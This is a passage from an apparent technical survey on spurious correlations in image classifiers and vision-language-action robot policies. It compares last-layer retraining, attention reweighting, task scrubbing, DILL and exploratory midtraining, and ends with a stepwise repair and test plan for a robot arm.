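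In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
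| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The retrained classifier misses far fewer cancers, but it raises about four times as many false alarms on benign lesions without a patch. The patch still seems to matter, since accuracy on malignant lesions is 13 points higher with one than without. No real malignant image had a patch, so the researchers had to paste patches in, and the new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting. This is a guess, but it's a good reason to stage mismatched scenes physically where possible. Le and colleagues also found units in the retained features that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. Retraining the last layer can change the weight of such a unit, but it can't separate the unit's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

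In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) traced much of this mixing to a step just before the last layer of common image networks, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. A feature may respond to the object in one place and to the spurious cue in another, and averaging combines the two responses into a single number. They replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which positions to weight, and retrained it together with the last layer.

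To measure the effect, they swapped the relevant part of a test image for another, then did the same with the spurious part, and compared how much each swap changed the output. The relevant part accounted for 69.9 percent of the change in the original network, 81.6 percent after last-layer retraining and 95.2 percent with the new module. The figure was 95.6 percent for a network trained without spurious correlation. The module gave no advantage on coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same positions. It also can't recover information that the earlier layers didn't encode.

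Even when a network has learned good features, the layers before the last may also favour the wrong ones. Ordinary ImageNet networks classify by shape in only 21.4 percent of images where shape and texture conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures, whereas training the whole network on such images gives 81.4 percent.

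All of this work used classifiers. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to keep the encoder and retrain the part that chooses actions. This recovered most of the lost reward for one of Hüyük and colleagues' maze agents. Large robot policies mix language and vision over many layers, and three methods from autumn 2026 intervene earlier in their training.

### Task scrubbing

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, wanted policies to rely more on the instruction without removing anything from the image. Their method, task scrubbing, borrows the set-up of adversarial removal. A small classifier learns to predict the task from the policy's visual features, and its training signal reaches the visual part of the network with the sign reversed. The visual weights therefore follow

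∇L_action − w∇L_task,

where L_action is the policy's usual loss, L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets the strength. The visual features keep changing to defeat the classifier, and the classifier keeps catching up. As a result, the picture becomes an unstable guide to the task during training, while the instruction stays the same.

Each experiment used two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and then swapped the cues. In LIBERO, the cue was the camera's viewpoint. In RoboTwin, another simulator, the robot had to place a block on a left or right mat, and the cue was the background colour. A shortcut means the robot attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instruction. The table gives average percentages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

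| Test | Model | Success, cues swapped | Shortcuts, cues swapped | Success, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| RoboTwin | π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA, untrained action part | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |

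On a real two-armed robot, the cues were the colour of a cup and a towel in the background. A SmolVLA variant with an older vision-language model followed the cues in all 40 swapped trials before scrubbing, and followed the instruction in all 40 afterwards.

For π0.5 in LIBERO, scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, but in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90 percent of the time. The averages don't show this difference, so anyone using the method should test the particular policy they plan to deploy.

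Scrubbing targets anything in the picture that predicts the task, whether or not the robot needs it. If a drawer appears only in recordings of the drawer task, the features that locate the drawer also identify the task, so scrubbing works against features the arm needs to open it. Gerigk and colleagues found that linear probes could still recover the task from the visual features after training. They didn't probe for object positions, which would be a more direct test for a new blind spot. The large drops on familiar pairs could mean that such information became harder to use, or that the policy now has to work out the task from the instruction and sometimes gets it wrong.

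Choosing w is difficult in practice. The researchers used values from 0.175 to 12, picked partly by success in trials with swapped cues. Someone without such trials would have little basis for choosing. The method also needs task labels, and nobody has yet shown how it behaves with more than two tasks.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried directly penalising attention to the image. This raised their measure of how much the instruction influences the internal action code to over 90 percent in every model they tested. Yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68 percent of swapped trials, so a high score on this measure does not guarantee that the robot will stop taking the shortcut.

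### Domain-invariant latent lookahead

The second method starts from an explicit list of visual changes that shouldn't matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, call it DILL. It first trains two video encoders on altered robot recordings. The alterations change the viewpoint, background, lighting, colours and image quality. The task encoder learns to give the same clip similar codes under two alterations, and the domain encoder learns to give different clips similar codes under the same alteration. Both minimise

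−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/τ)],

where zᵢ and zᵢ⁺ are the codes of a matching pair, sim is their cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The loss is low when a code is closer to its own partner than to the partners of other clips. A further term discourages correlation between the two encoders' outputs.

The policy then learns to use the current image and instruction to predict the task code of the next stretch of video. It also encodes the present scene, and training pushes this scene code to be uncorrelated with the domain code. The part of the policy that produces actions receives both the predicted task code and the scene code.

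Kim and colleagues tested DILL in LIBERO with five tasks recorded only from the left and five only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The table gives the results in percent and shows which parts of DILL mattered.

| Training | Familiar success | Swapped success | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68 | 0 | 73 |
| With altered recordings added | 82 | 2 | 69 |
| Also predicting an ordinary video code | 76 | 0 | 65 |
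| Predicting the task code only | 60 | 44 | 6 |
| Uncorrelated scene code only | 50 | 62 | 3 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 58 | 5 |

Adding varied recordings had almost no effect here, because the robot's own demonstrations still tied each task to a viewpoint. Making the scene code independent of the viewpoint worked well but lowered success in familiar conditions. The reason may be the same as with the lamp and the right lift, that a code with no information about a factor correlated with the task can't fully identify the task. The predicted task code doesn't have to be independent of the viewpoint, so it can supply the information the scene code lacks.

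In a test where a real robot arm had to pick out a red or blue target, the success rate with swapped viewpoints rose from 29.7 to 80.2 percent, and the rate of choosing the wrong target fell from 47.2 percent to zero. A version that used the present task code instead of the future one did equally well, so looking ahead wasn't what removed the shortcut.

As with any data augmentation, the wrong alterations could make the robot ignore information it needs. The accuracy of linear probes for viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise fell from 64.4 percent to 25.4 percent, close to the 21.7 percent expected by chance. That suits an arm that should ignore lighting, but it would be a poor starting point for one that later has to react to a warning light. The real arm could still tell red targets from blue ones, even though the alterations included colour changes.

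DILL showed two serious weaknesses on the broader LIBERO-Plus benchmark. It succeeded in 81.6 percent of ordinary trials, but in only 2.9 percent when the instruction changed and 21.4 percent when the robot started in a different state. OpenVLA-OFT reached 70.5 and 38.7 percent on the same two tests. Kim and colleagues say they designed DILL only for visual changes. They don't report these two figures for the same policy without DILL, so it is unclear whether the invariance training caused the weaknesses. They do warn that overly strong invariance can suppress useful information.

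### Exploratory midtraining

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the demonstrations, not the visual features. While one person steers the robot through a task, a second person interferes, for instance by taking a packed item back out of the box or changing the goal. The first person carries on without starting over. The researchers cut each recording into segments and label each segment with what it achieved, such as packing the sugar box into the medium tray. In a stage called midtraining, they train π0.5 further on these recordings before training it on a specific task.

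The interference was meant to teach the robot to recover from difficulties, but it probably also weakens shortcuts. When an item can return to the table at any time, similar scenes come with different instructions, so the scene predicts the next item less well. Kshitiz and colleagues counted 125 distinct moves of an item from one place to another in the real packing recordings, compared with 72 in the same amount of ordinary demonstrations.

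They then let two policies, one trained on the new recordings and one on ordinary demonstrations, practise packing nine items on a real robot. Each practised until it had 20 successful attempts to learn from. The figures out of 20 in the table come from test trials.

| | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item before practice | Chip bag instead of toy yak in 11 of 20 | An unnamed item in 3 of 20 |
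| Wrong item after practice | Gum after a failed grasp of the hand soap in 6 of 20 | None in 20 |
| All nine items packed, before and after | 4 of 20, then 4 of 20 | 12 of 20, then 17 of 20 |
| Attempts needed for 20 successes | 82 | 28 |

The fall from 3 to none could easily be chance, since 20 trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14 percent. The difference between the two policies is more convincing. The first column counts only particular mix-ups, so the policy in that column may also have packed other wrong items. Attempts counted as successful only if the robot followed the instructions, yet 20 of them didn't correct the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations.

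Kshitiz and colleagues also show attention maps in which attention goes from the words for an item to that item in the new policy, and elsewhere in the other one. The counts of packed items are the stronger evidence, given what Gerigk and colleagues found when they forced attention away from images.

Because this method suppresses no visual factor, it carries less risk of removing something useful. But it adds the robot's last 120 actions as an input, which could encourage the policy to repeat its own past actions. To guard against this, the researchers added noise to the action history and left it out of a fifth of the training examples. The history raised success from 41.6 to 57.6 percent on long simulated tasks that the policy hadn't trained on. The researchers didn't test separately whether it ever made the robot repeat a failed movement.

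### An order of repair for the robot arm

If the arm lifts the block to the wrong height whenever the lamp is in an unusual state, it makes sense to start with the repairs that are easy to check and least likely to remove anything.

1. Decode the block's height from the policy's input and from the code behind the goals and rewards, using images in which height, lamp and shadow vary separately.
2. If the height is lost, go back to the first place where it disappears. Correct the mask, the list of relevant factors or the faulty label column, or add a camera. Retrain that part and repeat the decoding before spending time on the policy. (With a soft mask the height is still in the input, so correcting the mask and retraining is enough.)
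3. If the height is unused, record high and low lifts with the lamp both on and off. Bridge recordings, artificial viewpoints or influence scores can reduce the number of new demonstrations.
4. Retrain only the last layers on a balanced selection of these recordings. Keep some combinations aside for the final test.
5. If the arm still follows the lamp, retrain the whole policy on the new data. Add scrubbing or an invariance objective only if that fails, and start with a low strength.

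The final test should use the physical arm, in trials that played no part in tuning the repair. The tester asks for high and low lifts under both lamp settings, moves the lamp between attempts so that the shadow doesn't reveal the height, and measures where the block ends up. The arm should succeed almost as often with unusual combinations of height and lamp setting as with familiar ones, and its success with familiar ones shouldn't have dropped. If the arm follows the lamp in none of 59 unusual trials, the true rate of this error is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

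The tester should then vary every other factor that a planned task depends on, including the block's colour if the arm will later sort blocks. If the arm now lifts correctly but no longer distinguishes red from blue, the repair is incomplete because it has replaced one blind spot with another.
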